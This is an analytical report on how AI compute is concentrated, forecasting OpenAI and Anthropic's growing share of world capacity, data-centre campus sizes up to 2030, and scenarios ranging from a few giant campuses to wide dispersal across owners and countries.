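A single developer can use many sites, so the sites' shares of compute don't show how much each developer uses. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute used about 38% of the world's operating AI capacity, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Much of the rest probably went to smaller language model companies, open-weight models, and systems that rank ads and posts or generate images and video.

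OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%, and their shares are growing. OpenAI's data centers went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. With better chips, its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead by starting the two companies at 20% and letting them grow fourfold a year in a world that grows threefold. Their combined share after $t$ years is

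$$s(t) = 0.20\times\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}.$$

Starting from 20%, the two companies' combined share would reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% just before the end of the fifth, in late 2030. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the result is sensitive to the inputs. If the starting share were 15%, the two companies would have 63% after five years. If their compute grew threefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 20% to 50% over the same period.

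Spending since then supports the forecast direction. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of the number of chips, especially for Anthropic, which has paid high prices for capacity at short notice. Hourly GPU rental prices also rose by about 30% in early 2026. But higher prices alone can't easily explain a gap this wide.

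Once the two companies use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only about as fast as chipmakers' output. Epoch AI estimates that to continue growing fourfold a year at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

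### More sites and fewer users

Compute can spread across more sites even as a few users hold a larger share of it. OpenAI, for example, has forecast that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI would need about ten campuses with Abilene's current power. No site under construction could supply all 12 GW, so the company can reach that total only by using more campuses.

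Six campuses that OpenAI uses or is likely to use would have about 16.3 million H100e at the end of 2028: the Stargate sites in New Mexico, Michigan, Abilene and the UAE, and Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Their effective number of sites would be 4.4, meaning they would be as dispersed as 4.4 equal campuses. Oracle owns or will own the chips at three of them, Microsoft at two and G42 probably at one, so the effective number of owners is about 2.4. OpenAI would be the main user of all six, although Microsoft will keep part of the Fairwater capacity for itself.

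Users can also become more concentrated without any construction, as when SpaceXAI rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

### Other forecasts to 2030

In 2025 Epoch AI found that the power of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. If that continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, that a single leading training run could need more than 4 GW by 2030. The two organizations also expected American AI power capacity to rise from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW.

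National shares have moved little by comparison. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In the 2025 supercomputer dataset, the shares were 75% and 15%. The two estimates cover different sets of chips, so the difference doesn't show that either share fell.

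| Source and date | Forecast | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest AI supercomputer needs 9 GW in 2030 | Power keeps doubling every year |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | One training run needs over 4 GW by 2030; US AI capacity exceeds 50 GW | Developers keep scaling up despite efficiency gains |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Developers prefer linked sites for training clusters above 10 GW | They first take as much power as they can get in one place |
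| Uptime Institute, January 2026 | 25% of the planned power at giant data centers comes into use | Half of proposals get built, and half of those reach full power |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic use about 80% of world compute within five years | They start at 20% and grow fourfold a year, the world threefold |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Largest site has 5.2 million H100e in January 2028 | The trend since August 2024 continues |
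| Europe 2031, undated | US keeps a little under 70% of world compute, Europe has 5 to 8% | Companies build most announced European sites; chip tools limit world growth |

The 9 GW and 4 GW forecasts are for different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. A training run can use only part of a supercomputer, and it can span several campuses. Neither forecast requires a single campus that large.

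Companies are ahead of the 9 GW forecast so far. Halving 9 GW for each year before mid-2030 gives about 0.75 GW for late 2026, and Colossus 2 already uses 1.5 to 1.9 GW including cooling and other overhead. The same calculation gives 2.25 GW for mid-2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have about 2.7 GW.

The faster trend in computing capacity is much harder to extend. If the largest site's capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year from Colossus 2's current size, it would reach about 190 million H100e at the end of 2030. Even with chips improving by 40% a year, the site would need 41 GW of IT power, close to what EPRI and Epoch AI expect for all AI in the United States. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $1.6 trillion. The lowest growth rate in Epoch AI's simulated range, 2.3-fold a year, would give 44 million H100e and 9.4 GW, roughly in line with the 2025 forecast.

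World capacity may not keep growing at its current pace either. If 2.5-fold growth required capital spending to keep rising by 70% a year, annual spending would go from about $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output.

The largest campus will gain share if its growth slows less than the growth of world capacity, and lose share if it slows more. A 9 GW campus with 30% overhead would hold about 32 million H100e at the end of 2030. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year until then, the campus would have 2% of the total, half of Colossus 2's share today. If world capacity only doubled each year, its share would be 6%. Transmission lines, permits and local opposition limit a single campus most directly, while shortages of memory chips and money limit the total. Existing forecasts don't show which set of constraints will be tighter.

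### A few dominant campuses

In 2030, each leading developer might do most of its frontier work on one or two campuses of 5 to 10 GW. The best evidence is that the size of the largest campus has stayed on trend for more than two years, even though individual sites ran late. Companies still prefer to get as much power as they can in one place, and opposition to new sites makes expanding permitted ones more valuable. A chip shortage could concentrate the work further, because a developer may gather its limited supply on its best campus.

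The plans to 2028 make a 9 GW campus in 2030 less likely. No site under construction on Epoch AI's list will exceed 2.3 GW of IT power by 2028, so a 9 GW campus would have to grow about threefold in two years or come from a project that has barely started. Crusoe's Wyoming campus, which could reach 10 GW, is the most obvious candidate.

Signs that the largest campuses were pulling ahead would include construction starting on a second multi-gigawatt phase at any campus, the largest site holding more than about 5% of world compute, and frontier training runs filling a whole gigawatt campus. The case for single sites would also be stronger if low-communication training failed at large scale.

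### Tens of linked campuses under the same companies

Developers could instead run fleets of campuses of 1 to 3 GW each, joined by fast networks. The sites under construction fit this pattern best. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have more than 1 GW of IT power today, but at least six American campuses are due to have more than that by the end of 2028, including New Carlisle at 1,925 MW. If American AI capacity reaches 50 GW in 2030, a developer with a fifth of it would have 10 GW, enough for three to ten such campuses. Five such developers would have dozens of campuses in total.

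Microsoft is building for this outcome with its network between Fairwater sites. OpenAI's power target also requires many sites, whatever training method it uses.

Nobody has yet named a frontier model that was trained across distant regions. The clearest evidence for linked campuses would be an announcement of such a run that gave the distance and the loss in efficiency. Another sign would be the largest site leveling off at 2 or 3 GW while its main user's total compute kept growing two- or threefold a year. But a developer could operate twenty campuses without ever training one model across several of them, if it used most of its chips to run experiments and answer users' questions.

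### Wide dispersal across owners and countries

The third possibility is that many more companies and governments will own and use enough compute to train leading models. More than 60% of the world's AI compute was outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025, so the chips for several more frontier developers already exist. Each year, better chips and algorithms greatly reduce the power needed to repeat an old frontier training run. Looser export rules, military risk to giant campuses in the Gulf, and European fears of dependence could push governments to fund their own sites.

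This outcome would require several current trends to reverse. The leading developers' share of compute is rising, the largest cloud companies' share of ownership has risen too, and American companies will use much of the new capacity abroad. Countries could therefore host new data centers without gaining a developer of their own, as the UAE may with Stargate.

A fall in the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic over the next two years would be early evidence of wide dispersal, especially if new developers gained that share rather than Google or Meta. A steady decline in the American share from 72% would also be early evidence, as would a frontier model trained on rented medium-sized sites. Small sites could join the largest runs only if low-communication training worked with hundreds of learners, and Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo used at most 16.
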